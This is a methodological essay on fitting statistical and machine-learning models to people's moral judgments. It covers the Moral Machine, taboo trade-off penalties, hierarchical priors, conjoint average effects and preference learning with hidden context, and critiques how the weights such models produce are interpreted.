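The mathematics shows why this tends to happen. Let *f* be the true share of people who would choose one side of a dilemma, *g* the model's prediction, and *y* the share in the data, which equals *f* plus random noise. Then, on average,

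(y − g)² = (f − g)² + variance of the noise

Only the first term on the right reflects the model's faults. With millions of dilemmas, the largest gaps between *y* and *g* will mostly occur where the noise is largest. Comparing the model with the network's predictions removes the noise term but adds the network's errors, so it helps only if those errors are smaller than the noise. Nobody can observe *f* to check this, so Agrawal and colleagues assumed it was true once the network predicted better than the readable model.

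Random noise can hardly explain the 99.4%, however. If the true share were 17%, chance would very rarely move the result for 649 people by more than five percentage points. A recording fault, or somebody submitting the same answer hundreds of times, seems more likely. Training on many similar dilemmas kept this result from distorting the network's prediction. For the same reason, the network would tend to miss a real exception, where people judged one unusual combination differently from all similar ones. Particularists expect such exceptions. The 44 similar dilemmas make one very unlikely here, but a rarer case might have no similar dilemmas to compare it with.

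### What one percentage point contained

The researchers repeated the process four times. They tested each model on dilemmas that they had not used to fit it.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Duties only | 0.630 |
| Summed values of the characters | 0.719 |
| Both | 0.756 |
| With the six contrasts | 0.760 |
| With further contrasts, such as doctors against others | 0.764 |
| With two-way combinations | 0.764 |
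| With three-way combinations (final readable model) | 0.768 |
| Neural network | 0.768 |
| Empirical upper bound | 0.804 |

The upper bound is not comparable with the other figures because Agrawal and colleagues did not compute it on held-out answers. They used the majority answer to each dilemma to predict the same answers that had produced it. If three people answer a dilemma by tossing coins, all three agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise. The majority answer therefore matches 75% of their answers on average, although nobody could expect to predict more than half of a new set. The true accuracy ceiling for a model that does not know who is answering is therefore probably below 0.804, and the remaining gap of 3.6 points does not measure the moral considerations that the model still lacks.

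The final model was only 1.2 points more accurate than the model with "both". Agrawal and colleagues suspected that this small gain reflected several distinct moral patterns, and tested three of them in new experiments. They registered their predictions in advance and recruited 2,086 online workers.

The readable model had learned to favour humans over animals, but it made errors when the human was a criminal. In the experiment, people chose to save either a dog or a human, who was a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal at a rate 11 to 28% lower than the others. For example, when the human was crossing legally in the car's path, 65% saved the criminal and 88% saved the homeless man.

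**Children crossing illegally.** In the Moral Machine data, adding an adult to each side made little difference when a child was crossing legally. When a child was crossing illegally in the car's path, about 65% of people saved the child instead of an old person, but only about 52% saved the child's side when an adult was added to each side. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking the law but not an adult. In the new experiment, three of the four differences they predicted were statistically significant. However, their table of results shows people saving the child's side more often when an adult was present, which is the opposite of the original data. Either the column labels are swapped or the effect reversed, so this is the least secure of the three findings.

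**The benefit of the doubt.** Without a crossing signal, people can't tell whether a pedestrian is crossing legally. When the car was heading for a woman and the alternative was a man, people treated her as about halfway between a legal and an illegal pedestrian. When the car was heading for the man, only 14% of people saved him, compared with a halfway point of 25%. The same happened with large people and athletes. All eight predictions in this experiment were correct.

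Agrawal and colleagues interpret the first result as dehumanisation, meaning that people deny criminals a protection they give other humans. They argue that the weight for "criminal" already accounts for any wish to punish. That is true only if the wish to punish counts equally whoever is on the other side of the dilemma, which the model assumes. The experiment shows that people treat criminals differently, but it can't show why.

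Accuracy hides patterns like these partly because many of them affect only a small share of dilemmas. If one dilemma in a hundred sets a criminal against an animal, raising accuracy on those from 40% to 60% adds only 0.2 percentage points overall. Accuracy also depends only on which side a model favours, not on how strongly. If 65% of people would save the criminal, a model that predicts 88% support and one that predicts 65% will both match 65% of the answers, although only the second has learned that the criminal's status matters. Two models with the same accuracy may therefore have captured different moral distinctions.

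### Weights depend on the other features

The final readable model has just over 200 weights, and some of them look absurd on their own. The weight for a man is 0.339 and the weight for a dog is 0.333, as if people considered them almost equally worth saving. But the model has moved most of the difference into other features. Consider a man in the car's path and a dog in the other lane, with no crossing signal:

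| Contribution to the man's advantage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Man's weight minus dog's weight | 0.006 |
| Humans against animals | 1.034 |
| Car heading for humans, in such a dilemma | 0.828 |
| Penalty for swerving | −0.427 |
| Total | 1.441 |

The choice formula turns 1.441 into a probability of 81% that people will save the man. In the data, 79% did.

Agrawal and colleagues also tried a more automatic method. They started with a model that had 1,562 features, including two-way and three-way combinations, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights might be zero. The final model had 181 features and an accuracy of 0.758, lower than the readable model had reached after one round. Its weights were 0.692 for a man and 0.152 for a dog. Both models learned from the same people, so neither pair of weights can be "the" value people place on a man or a dog. A quoted weight is hard to interpret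 without knowing which other features were in the model.

The automatic search did worse because it never tested a feature as complex as "all humans on one side, all animals on the other", which depends on all twenty characters. A person who read the list of disagreements could see it immediately, but the method then depends on what the reader notices. Agrawal and colleagues write that age was the feature "most salient to us" in one group of dilemmas, and other researchers might have described the same group differently.

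They also acknowledge that the choice-model form they assumed throughout may be wrong. The network can reveal a missing combination of inputs but not a missing input. If something outside the network's inputs influenced visitors, such as the dilemma they had judged just before, neither model could learn that influence.

### Thresholds, dropped features and changed minds

Few studies of real allocation decisions can collect enough answers for this method. Even in the second kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people gave at most 31,200 answers in total. Researchers can also use interviews to check a model's form. Keswani and colleagues asked twenty people to each judge three pairs of kidney patients and explain their reasons. Ten of the twenty used thresholds or treated a feature in some other way that a single weight cannot represent.

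Several interviewees counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. The interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average, so the threshold may have come partly from the briefing. Others disregarded a feature they cared about when the patients hardly differed on it. One person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time and decided based on a five-year difference in life expectancy. For some, the importance of one feature depended on another. For example, dependents mattered only if they were young.

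A modeller can accommodate many of these habits by changing the features. "Waited at least five years" can replace the number of years, and an extra term can make dependents count only when they are young. Another interviewee's rule is harder to accommodate. This person compared the years of life each patient would gain, and looked at dependents "only if the first factor is close". The rule resembles a lexicographic rule, which decides by the most important feature and looks at the next only to break ties, except that here a near-tie was enough. Suppose "close" means five years or less, and there are three patients:

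| Patient | Years gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 |
| B | 16 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 2 |

A and B are close, so B wins on dependents, and C beats B for the same reason. But A would gain eight years more than C, so A beats C, and the choices form a cycle. A choice model that gives each patient a single score cannot reproduce this, because if B scores higher than A and C higher than B, C must also score higher than A. It will get at least one of the three choices wrong, no matter how many features go into the scores. To predict all three, the model would need a feature that describes the pair, such as whether the years differ by more than five. The contrast between humans and animals in Agrawal's model is a feature of this kind.

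Combining many people's answers can hide rules like these. If everyone ignores waiting time below some threshold, but people's thresholds are spread evenly from one year to ten, the share of people who count a patient's wait rises steadily with its length. The combined choices then look as if everyone gave each year the same weight. A linear model could therefore predict the combined choices well without describing how any one person decides.

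The interviewees may not have described their rules accurately. People in Morris's study were poor at reporting their own shortcuts, and Keswani and colleagues note that interviewees often confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. A better test of a claimed five-year threshold would be to present the interviewee with patients who had waited four, five and six years and see whether the choices changed abruptly at five.

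Four of the twenty also changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours should not matter, but then used them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Two others changed their minds about dependents when asked for their reasons. A model with fixed weights would average the earlier view with the later one and might represent neither. Few people in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study said that reflection had changed their judgments of the trolley dilemmas, but nobody asked them to explain those judgments. If explaining a judgment can change it, a hospital that wants its officers' considered views should probably collect the judgments after the discussion.

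### Trade-offs that people resist

A weighted sum also assumes that a large enough gain on one feature can make up for a loss on any other. *Taboo trade-off aversion* (Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues, 2018) gives an everyday example of people resisting this. Someone who values their time at 20 euros an hour is happy to spend an hour travelling to a friend's house and back. In theory they should at least consider paying the friend 20 euros to make the trip instead, but most people would find the suggestion offensive. Psychologists call an exchange taboo if it involves giving up something people regard as sacred, such as a life or a friendship, for an ordinary good such as money.

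Chorus and colleagues added a penalty for such exchanges to the choice model:

score = weighted sum of features − penalty, if the option makes a taboo trade-off

The penalty applies when an option accepts more deaths in return for lower taxes, but not when it raises taxes to prevent deaths. A large enough benefit can still outweigh the penalty, so the model represents people who dislike the trade-off rather than people who would refuse it whatever the benefit.

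In their experiment, 99 Dutch car commuters each judged sixteen transport schemes. Every scheme raised or lowered car tax, travel time, serious injuries and deaths by fixed amounts. The estimated penalty was 0.44, not far below the weight of 0.57 for twenty minutes of daily travel, but it fell just short of significance on a standard two-sided test. Leaving the penalty out barely changed how well the model fitted, but it made the weights for deaths and injuries about 10% larger and those for tax and time about 10% smaller.

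The scheme with the most taboo trade-offs combined lower taxes and shorter journeys with more injuries and deaths. It won 29% support, whereas the ordinary model predicted 21% and the model with the penalty predicted 24%. Both models underestimated support for this scheme, so the experiment is only weak evidence for the penalty.

The researchers also wanted a separate penalty for each combination, such as deaths for tax or injuries for time. These penalties were identifiable in principle, meaning that with enough data only one set of values would fit best. They recovered the penalties from 9,600 simulated choices, but the 1,584 real choices were too few to estimate them.

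A larger study found a much bigger effect. Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025), in *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, asked 708 Dutch people to choose between health insurance policies that differed only in the monthly premium and the number of patients who would die because of inadequate coverage. They fitted both forms of the model to the same 9,912 choices.

| | Without penalty | With penalty |
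|---|---|---|
| Weight per 1,000 deaths | −0.040 | −0.027 |
| Weight per euro of monthly premium | −0.020 | −0.047 |
| Value of saving 1,000 lives (euros a month) | 1.98 | 0.57 |

The value of lives in the last row is lower in the second model because part of it has moved to the penalty. When a policy cuts premiums below their present level and lets more patients die, the penalty adds 20.26 euros a month, however many patients die. From these figures we can calculate how much cheaper such a policy would have to be for people to split evenly between it and the safer one. If it causes 15,000 more deaths, the two models nearly agree, at 29.6 euros without the penalty and 28.9 with it. If it causes 1,000 more deaths, the results are about 2 euros without the penalty and 21 with it. A government deciding whether to fund a drug for a rare disease could therefore reach opposite conclusions from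 the same survey, depending on which form of the model its analysts chose.

The model with the penalty fitted significantly better, but neither fitted well, with adjusted scores of about 0.03 and 0.04 on a scale where Chorus's models reached 0.34. The penalty also varied between people. When Smeele and colleagues divided their participants into three groups, one would pay 38 euros a month to avoid the more serious kind of taboo trade-off, and another only 7. Their procedure set a penalty to zero whenever a group seemed to welcome taboo trade-offs, because that would contradict the theory. This may be a sensible way to deal with careless answers, but it means the published groups could not have shown such a preference. In a second experiment, on organ transplants, the penalty was not significant for the sample as a whole.

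Health researchers have rarely made this comparison. *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics* (Smeele, Chorus and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 277 studies and found only one health-related choice experiment that used anything other than the standard decision rule. That experiment used a model with a taboo penalty.

### Learning the contexts from the judgments

Another approach leaves more of the choice of features to a computer. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) present COMETH, a system designed to learn from people's judgments which circumstances make the same act more or less acceptable. They wrote 300 short scenarios about six kinds of act: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying for self-interest, stealing and illegal protest. They divided 101 participants into six groups, and each group judged 50 scenarios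 by answering "blame", "neutral" or "support".

COMETH works in three stages. First, a language model extracts the main act from each scenario, so that the system compares shootings with shootings and lies with lies. A second program groups scenarios about the same act if people gave each answer in similar proportions, and Morlat and colleagues call these groups moral contexts. Finally, a language model identifies yes-or-no features that the scenarios in a context share, and the system learns a weight for each feature so that it can assign new scenarios to a context.

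In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. About 59% of participants supported the farmer, 24% were neutral and 18% blamed him. COMETH put the scenario in a context with a similar pattern of answers and gave it features including "late at night", "rural barn" and "armed attacker". The description does not say that the stranger was armed. The language model may have filled a gap in the story, as people do, but the invented detail becomes part of the data and could receive a weight.

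The groups also depend on the researchers' choices. A scenario joins an existing context only if its answers differ from that context's average by less than a set threshold, and two contexts merge if they differ by less than a second threshold. Morlat and colleagues chose both thresholds by testing the program on artificial data with five known patterns. Different thresholds could produce more or fewer moral contexts from the same judgments. Because the program groups scenarios by people's answers, not by the circumstances of each scenario, two acts of theft can share a context even if people excused one because the thief was starving and the other because the victim was a criminal.

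COMETH's prediction matched the most common human answer in about 60% of scenarios. When Morlat and colleagues asked the same language models for a verdict directly, the models matched that answer in only about 30%. Guessing at random among three answers would score about 33%, so the direct method was a very weak baseline. One of the models scored from 41% to 64% depending on how the researchers worded the question, which suggests that better wording alone could have closed much of the gap.

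## Testing priors and the pooling of many people

After choosing a model's features and form, researchers still have to decide how much one person's answers should count as evidence about another's values, and how to summarise a population whose members disagree. Either decision can change the conclusion they draw from the same answers.

### How a group makes up for missing answers

Each Moral Machine visitor gave few answers, so Kim and colleagues used a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's weights partly from their own answers and partly from their group's. The prior for each member's weights is a bell curve around the group's average, and it is wider for features on which members disagree more. The model also allows weights to vary together. For example, someone who gives extra weight to babies will probably also give extra weight to pregnant women.

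The fitting procedure estimates all the weights together. A visitor who never saw a pregnant character still receives a weight for pregnancy, based on the group's average and that visitor's own answers about babies.

Kim and colleagues compared this model with simpler ones on samples of 4 to 128 people. One simpler model estimated each person's weights separately, so adding more people did not improve it. Another gave everyone the same weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the hierarchical model's lead over the first to its use of information about the group, and its lead over the second to its allowance for individual differences. But both simpler models also ignored how weights vary together, so neither comparison isolates one cause.

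### What the prior does to one weight

Suppose a triage officer's own answers suggest a weight of 1.0 for a patient's dependents, with a standard error of 0.5, which is the typical size of the error in such an estimate. The average among the officer's colleagues is 0.2. If the prior is a bell curve, the model combines the two figures as follows:

estimate = group mean + *k* × (own estimate − group mean)

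*k* = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

The spread is how widely officers' weights vary around the group mean under the prior. With a spread of 0.25, *k* is 0.0625/0.3125 = 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.36. With a spread of 1.0, *k* is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.84. The officer's answers are the same in both cases, but the second estimate is more than twice the first.

If the same officer's weight for waiting time were 0.6, the narrower prior would imply that dependents matter less than waiting time, and the wider prior would imply that they matter more. Accuracy might not reveal this difference, because when two patients differ only in their dependents, both weights predict that the officer will choose the patient with dependents.

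The prior matters less as the officer answers more questions:

| Standard error of the officer's own estimate | Estimate with spread 0.25 | Estimate with spread 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 (about 4 times as many answers) | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 (about 25 times as many answers) | 0.89 | 0.99 |

A hierarchical model usually estimates the spread from the group's answers instead of fixing it in advance. But the spread then needs its own prior, which can have a large effect when the group is small or each person answers few questions.

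Pulling individual estimates towards the group average also makes people look more alike than they are. If officers' true weights had a spread of 0.25 and each officer's own estimate had a standard error of 0.5, the model's best estimates would have a spread of only about 0.11 (0.25 × √0.2). The political scientists Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) warn in *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data* that hierarchical models pull individual estimates heavily towards the average when people complete few tasks relative to the number of weights. A chart of such estimates can therefore hide much of a group's disagreement.

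The prior that Kim and colleagues chose can also have the opposite effect. They used the same spread for two things: how far members differ from their group's average, and how far that average is likely to be from zero. Suppose the members of a group all strongly favour humans over pets, with an average weight of 2.0 and a spread of 0.2. The prior treats that average as extremely unlikely, because it is ten spreads from zero, so the fitted model has to widen the spread. If we knew everyone's weights exactly and made no further assumption about the spread, the best estimate would be:

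spread² = (*N* × 0.2² + 2.0²) / (*N* + 1)

This gives a spread of about 0.9 for a group of four people and 0.28 for a group of 99, the number of Danish visitors in Kim and colleagues' example. In a very small group, apparent disagreement about a feature that everyone cares about could come almost entirely from the prior.

### Refitting the model with other priors

Sivill suspected that Kim and colleagues had chosen their priors mainly for convenience, and tested alternatives on data from a German driving study. Sivill preferred these data to answers from a game-like website, whose visitors might get bored or not take the questions seriously. The participants drove a car in virtual reality and had to choose between two lanes with people in them, such as a boy, an old man or a kneeling man. In some cases the driver's own life was at stake. Of 216 volunteers, 201 completed the study, which had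 24 test scenarios. A version of Kim's model with six features correctly predicted 82% of held-out decisions.

The model did better than one that gave all six features a weight of 1. Sivill takes this as apparent support for moral principles unique to individuals, but a model could beat the equal-weight model just by learning that most people favor a boy over an old man.

Sivill then changed three of the priors.

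Kim and colleagues used a prior with a setting, η, that controls how strongly it favors unrelated weights. They set η to 2, while Sivill found that 1, which weakens this effect, gave the highest accuracy. With six features, this change raises the standard deviation of each correlation under the prior only from 0.33 to 0.38, so the gain in accuracy is weak evidence about how people's moral principles are related.

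**How much people differ.** According to Sivill, Kim and colleagues assumed that people cluster tightly around their group's average. Sivill replaced this assumption with a half-Cauchy prior, which allows almost any spread, and the improvement in accuracy was statistically significant. In the triage example, this is like moving from the column for a spread of 0.25 towards the column for 1.0.

Under a bell-curve prior, people far from the average are extremely rare. Sivill tried a Student-t distribution, whose heavier tails allow for more of them. The table applies both priors to two triage officers, using a group mean of 0.2, a spread of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.5.

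| Weight suggested by the officer's own answers | Estimate with a bell curve | Estimate with a Student-t distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3.0 | 0.76 | 2.35 |

The two priors treat a fairly typical officer almost identically. But the bell-curve prior nearly erases the unusual officer's views, while the Student-t prior mostly preserves them. If only one officer in a hundred were like this, average accuracy would be almost the same under both priors.

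The model that combined the changes had the highest accuracy on one division of the data into training and test sets, but the half-Cauchy model was the most consistent across divisions. Sivill presents these comparisons mostly as plots and doesn't state the size of the gains. Sivill judges the priors mainly by accuracy, without comparing the weights each one produces. The refits are therefore good evidence that predictions depend on the prior, but they don't show whether the relative weights, such as those of the boy and the old man, changed too.

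### The gain from the questionnaire

After driving, participants rated statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others" from 1 to 7. Accuracy was highest, at 85.5%, when Sivill centred each person's prior halfway between the group's average weights and that person's ratings. Sivill treats the ratings as the person's deontological beliefs, meaning beliefs about which acts are right or wrong in themselves, and takes the result as support for the theory that such beliefs influence how people weigh outcomes.

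A simpler explanation is that the new model had more information about each person. Wojtowicz and colleagues likewise improved their predictions by letting people correct statements about their values, without assuming that those people followed rules. Timing is another problem, because participants gave their ratings after making every driving decision, including those that Sivill later held out as a test. Someone who had just sacrificed himself in the simulator might have rated self-protection lower as a result. The ratings could then help to predict the test decisions partly because those decisions had influenced the ratings.

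The formula also mixes two scales. Taken literally, it combines a group weight of 0.2 with a neutral rating of 4 to give a centre of 2.1, so the model would start by assigning a strong preference to a person with no opinion. Accuracy varied a lot between splits of the data, so some of the 3.5-point gain may be luck.

Shuffling the ratings among participants would be a useful test. If accuracy stayed at 85.5%, the gain could not have come from anything personal in the ratings. If accuracy fell, the ratings would contain information about individuals, but this wouldn't show that people had applied rules. Asking for the ratings before the drive would prevent the decisions from influencing the ratings, though the ratings might then influence the decisions.

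### More varied dilemmas and lopsided populations

Sivill also applied Kim's method to 20 more varied dilemmas, on topics ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. These dilemmas shared no obvious list of features, so Sivill tried lists of different lengths. Accuracy rose up to seven features and then fell. With eleven, the fitting procedure did not converge.

Sivill is right not to conclude that seven features are enough to describe people's moral preferences. Twenty dilemmas provide only twenty different combinations of features, however many people answer them. If just one dilemma involves a bear, the weight for "animal attack" will also include the effect of anything else unusual about that story, and the two can't be separated using these data. More participants would make the weight more precise but wouldn't clarify what it measures.

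Wiedeman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested what happens when people's weights do not follow a bell curve. They simulated populations of 3,000 people with the same average weights and correlations, but with weight distributions that were lopsided to different degrees. They gave a hierarchical model the true averages and correlations, so the bell curve was its only wrong assumption. A neural network without that assumption predicted better when the weights were lopsided.

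Even so, the hierarchical model beat a model with no prior in every population, so a moderately wrong prior was better than none. The network learned only from the group and made the same prediction for everyone, and fine-tuning it on eight answers from a particular person did not significantly help. A hospital could not use the network to learn how its triage officers differ, even though the network's predictions were more accurate.

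### What an average effect measures

Awad and colleagues got the Moral Machine's main results by pooling everyone's answers, not by fitting a hierarchical model. For each factor, they reported an average marginal component effect. This is the difference between the probability of sparing characters with an attribute and the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one, averaged over everything else that varied. The 49-point preference for sparing the young is one of these effects.

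This measure comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between options whose features the researcher has randomised. It is popular because randomisation lets researchers estimate it without a prior or a particular form of choice model. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, prove that the effect can point in the opposite direction from the majority's preference, even when everyone answers rationally. A positive effect therefore doesn't show that most people favour the feature, though readers often interpret it that way.

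For example, suppose patients differ in two yes-or-no features, being a health worker (X) and having a good prognosis (Y). Sixty per cent of people choose the patient with the better prognosis and favour health workers only to break ties. The other 40% object to any privilege for health workers, so they always choose the patient who isn't one and use prognosis to break ties. A survey pairs patients at random, with each combination of features equally likely. People choose between identical patients with equal probability.

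| Patient | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Share of choices won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y without X | 2 | 1 | 72.5% |
| X and Y | 1 | 3 | 67.5% |
| Neither | 4 | 2 | 32.5% |
| X without Y | 3 | 4 | 27.5% |

Among the 60%, being a health worker raises a patient's chance of winning by 25 percentage points, because it matters only when the prognoses are equal. Among the 40%, it lowers the chance by 50 points. The average effect is:

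0.6 × 0.25 − 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.05

The published result would be that being a health worker counts against a patient, although 60% of people favour health workers when everything else is equal.

Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to show how a feature affects an option's share of the vote. Rival candidates in an election nearly always differ in several ways, so a preference that only breaks ties decides few votes. In the example, adding X to a randomly chosen option would lower its vote share by five points on average, which is what a party choosing a candidate needs to know. Acharya and colleagues, whose second author helped introduce the measure to political science, agree that it is valuable for this purpose but argue that other questions require data on individual preferences.

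The reply works well for elections but is less helpful for moral conclusions. The average effect depends on which options the survey presents. Suppose 90% of the patients had a good prognosis instead of half. The two patients in a pair would then have the same prognosis 82% of the time, so the tie-breaker would matter more often. The effect among the 60% would rise to 0.41, and the average would be 0.6 × 0.41 − 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.046. The effect of being a health worker is now positive, although nobody has changed their mind. A hospital would have to know which mix of patients was relevant before using either figure.

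A reversal is much less likely for the Moral Machine's result on age. When a dilemma sets the young against the old, an effect of 49 points means that visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time. Someone who prefers to spare the old, all else being equal, may still spare the young when other factors are more important. If those factors favour each side equally often, this will happen in at most half of the dilemmas. Let *p* be the share of visitors who prefer to spare the young. Then:

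0.745 ≤ *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*), so *p* ≥ 0.49

The share of visitors who favoured the young would be as low as 49% only if those visitors always spared the young and everyone else used age only to break ties. A majority therefore almost certainly favoured the young. For an effect of 10 points, the same calculation gives a minimum share of only 10%, so we can infer little from weak effects about how many people lean each way.

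Studies of real surveys suggest that weak average effects can hide very different preferences. Acharya and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 1,191 people each judged three pairs of political candidates. A candidate's gender had an average effect near zero, but the researchers estimated that 83% of respondents preferred women. For most of them, gender accounted for only about 3% of what drove their choices. A candidate's empathy also had almost no average effect, because 49% of respondents favoured empathetic candidates and 51% opposed them.

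These percentages depend on a model too. Three choices are too few to reveal one person's preferences, so a neural network inferred them from fifteen characteristics, such as party, age and education. Two people with the same characteristics receive the same estimate even if they disagree. Many of the estimates are also close to zero, so small errors could put people on the wrong side of it. The 83% is not a reliable count and is best read as evidence that a near-zero average can hide a widespread mild preference.

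Researchers have started to warn readers about pooled averages. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) notes that its average effects are not majority preferences and may even have the opposite sign from them. But pooled effects are still a common standard of comparison. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) scores language models by how far their nine average effects are from those of all Moral Machine visitors combined. If half the visitors strongly favoured one side on some factor and half favoured the other, a language model that ignored the factor would match the average perfectly even though it agreed with none of them.

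### Differences that the data do not record

Fitting a choice model to everyone's answers does not avoid the problem. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the model's data. It includes who gave each answer, what mood they were in and how they understood the instructions. They focus mainly on chatbots, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of replies, usually without recording who made each choice.

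They prove that a standard choice model ranks options by Borda count if it can give each option any score and has enough comparisons between randomly selected pairs. Borda count is a voting rule that scores an option by how often people prefer it to the others. The last column of the table of patients is a Borda count, so a choice model trained on those answers would give its highest score to the patient with a good prognosis who isn't a health worker. Yet 60% of people prefer the health worker with a good prognosis to every other patient.

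The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% pretended that the top-ranked patient was their last choice, that patient's score would fall from 72.5% to 42.5%, and their own favourite would come first. Triage officers who knew that their answers would train an allocation system could do the same.

Paired choices also don't record how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant leaves each of the richer 80% worse off by 1 unit and each of the other 20% better off by 10 units. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the aim is to maximise the average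 benefit. But 80% of the comparisons would favour leaving it out, and the comparisons would be exactly the same if poorer students gained only 0.1 units. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

As a partial remedy, they train a model to give each option a range of scores instead of a single one. A wide range may mean that people are judging the option by different standards. They summarise the ranges with *r*², the share of the variation in scores that the recorded features explain. They tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two chatbot replies and others the less harmful. In one version of the method, *r*² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined.

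The drop shows that the method can detect a large hidden difference. A reader who saw only the 0.53 could not tell what caused it, because careless answers also lower *r*². In a moral dataset, a low *r*² would be a reason to ask people why they chose as they did.

The ranges can also guide decisions. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each reply by the low end of its range, so that a reply had to be acceptable under both standards. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary model preferred the harmful reply for 25% of these prompts, compared with 13% for the best cautious version, which was two points less accurate at judging helpfulness. For moral choices, this caution would favour options that few people strongly reject over those that a majority likes best. That may be a good policy, but adopting it is a moral decision about how to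 treat disagreement, which can't be derived from the data.

### Checks on a published model

A study should refit its model using priors with a narrower spread, a wider spread and heavier tails, and report the weights from each refit as well as the accuracy. Suppose a hospital's model predicts 80% of triage decisions under every prior, but its weight for dependents ranges from 0.36 to 0.84. The hospital can rely on the predictions for similar cases, but it can't say how much its officers value dependents. If the weight stayed between 0.80 and 0.84, the choice of prior wouldn't be a serious worry. Researchers should also choose the priors before looking at the test answers, since trying many and reporting the most accurate will make the model look better than it is.

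Results by subgroup can reveal disagreement that an average hides, but average effects are a poor way to compare subgroups because each effect is measured against a reference level. Suppose a survey asks which of three aims a law should have. Group 1 chooses laws with aim A 40% of the time and laws with aim B 55% of the time. For group 2, the figures are 60% and 55%. Relative to A, the effect of B is +15 points in group 1 and −5 in group 2, so the groups seem to disagree about B when they actually disagree about A. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 14,239 people about AI regulation, avoids this problem by focusing on marginal means, which in this example are the percentages themselves (40%, 55% and 60%). But marginal means are still averages, so they can hide disagreement within a group.

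Scores for whole countries also need care, because they may show only how countries compare with one another. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes a rescaled version of the Moral Machine results in which the country with the weakest preference scores 0 and the one with the strongest scores 1. If the measured preference for sparing the young ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 across countries, the country at 0.2 would score 0 even though its respondents favoured the young.

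Small subgroups also produce uncertain results. A group with a tenth of the participants has standard errors about three times as large as the full sample's, and *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) notes that many survey experiments are already too small to detect such differences reliably. When researchers compare twenty subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, on average about one will look unusual by chance.

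Dividing people into subgroups reveals disagreement only if it follows a recorded characteristic. If triage officers of the same age, sex and training disagree about dependents, dividing them by those characteristics won't separate them. It is better to ask each person many more questions. Boerstler and colleagues asked each participant in their kidney studies for 600 answers, which is enough to fit a separate model to each person with little reliance on a prior, and then count how many people hold each view.

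## Deciding whether the weights show how people judge

Suppose a model fitted to a triage officer's decisions gives a weight of 0.8 to having dependents, and the hospital reports on that basis that the officer favours some patients because they have dependents. The report is true only if having dependents affected the officer's judgment, in roughly the way the formula combines it with other features, and the officer thinks it ought to count. A model can predict the officer's decisions very accurately even if none of this is true.

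### Predicting a judge without describing the judge

The psychologist Paul Hoffman argued in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960) that even a model that predicts every verdict perfectly does not reveal the mental process behind the verdicts. In his example, a judge could combine two pieces of information, X and Y, using either X + Y or the square root of X² + Y² + 2XY. The two formulas always give the same answer when X and Y are positive, so nobody could tell from the judge's answers which one the judge was using.

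Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, but their crystals have different structures, which the chemical formula leaves out. Hoffman thought a formula for someone's judgments could likewise be accurate and useful but incomplete. The incompleteness did not trouble him, because he wanted models for prediction and for building theories. It matters more to someone who wants to know an officer's reasons.

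One of Hoffman's examples was a psychologist, D, who rated people's sociability from eight personality scores. D described looking for an overall pattern, in which some scores mattered only in pairs or when they were extreme. Hoffman built a model from this description, and its predictions correlated at 0.88 with D's ratings. A plain weighted sum did slightly better, at 0.91. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are.

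D may still have been looking for patterns. A weighted sum can closely imitate many other rules when a higher score nearly always points toward the same judgment, and Hoffman's formula was only one way to translate D's description. Weighted sums also don't always fit best. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), a reanalysis of clinicians' judgments of mental disorder, models that accounted for how widely a patient's scores were scattered fitted better than the linear model.

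Two other judges estimated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information, then divided 100 points among the nine to show how much each had mattered. A weighted sum of the nine predicted the first judge's estimates almost perfectly, after allowing for the judge's own inconsistency, but left about 18% of the variation in the second judge's estimates unexplained. Yet the second judge's points matched the fitted weights closely, while the first judge's differed noticeably on three of the nine items. Two people are too few to generalise from, but the first judge's results show that a model can fit someone's judgments very well with weights that differ from that person's own account.

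A feature can even receive a large weight when the judge ignored it. Suppose a hospital's severity score adds points for a patient's condition and points for age, and an officer looks only at the condition. The records contain the severity score and the age points, but not the condition by itself. Since

condition = severity score − age points,

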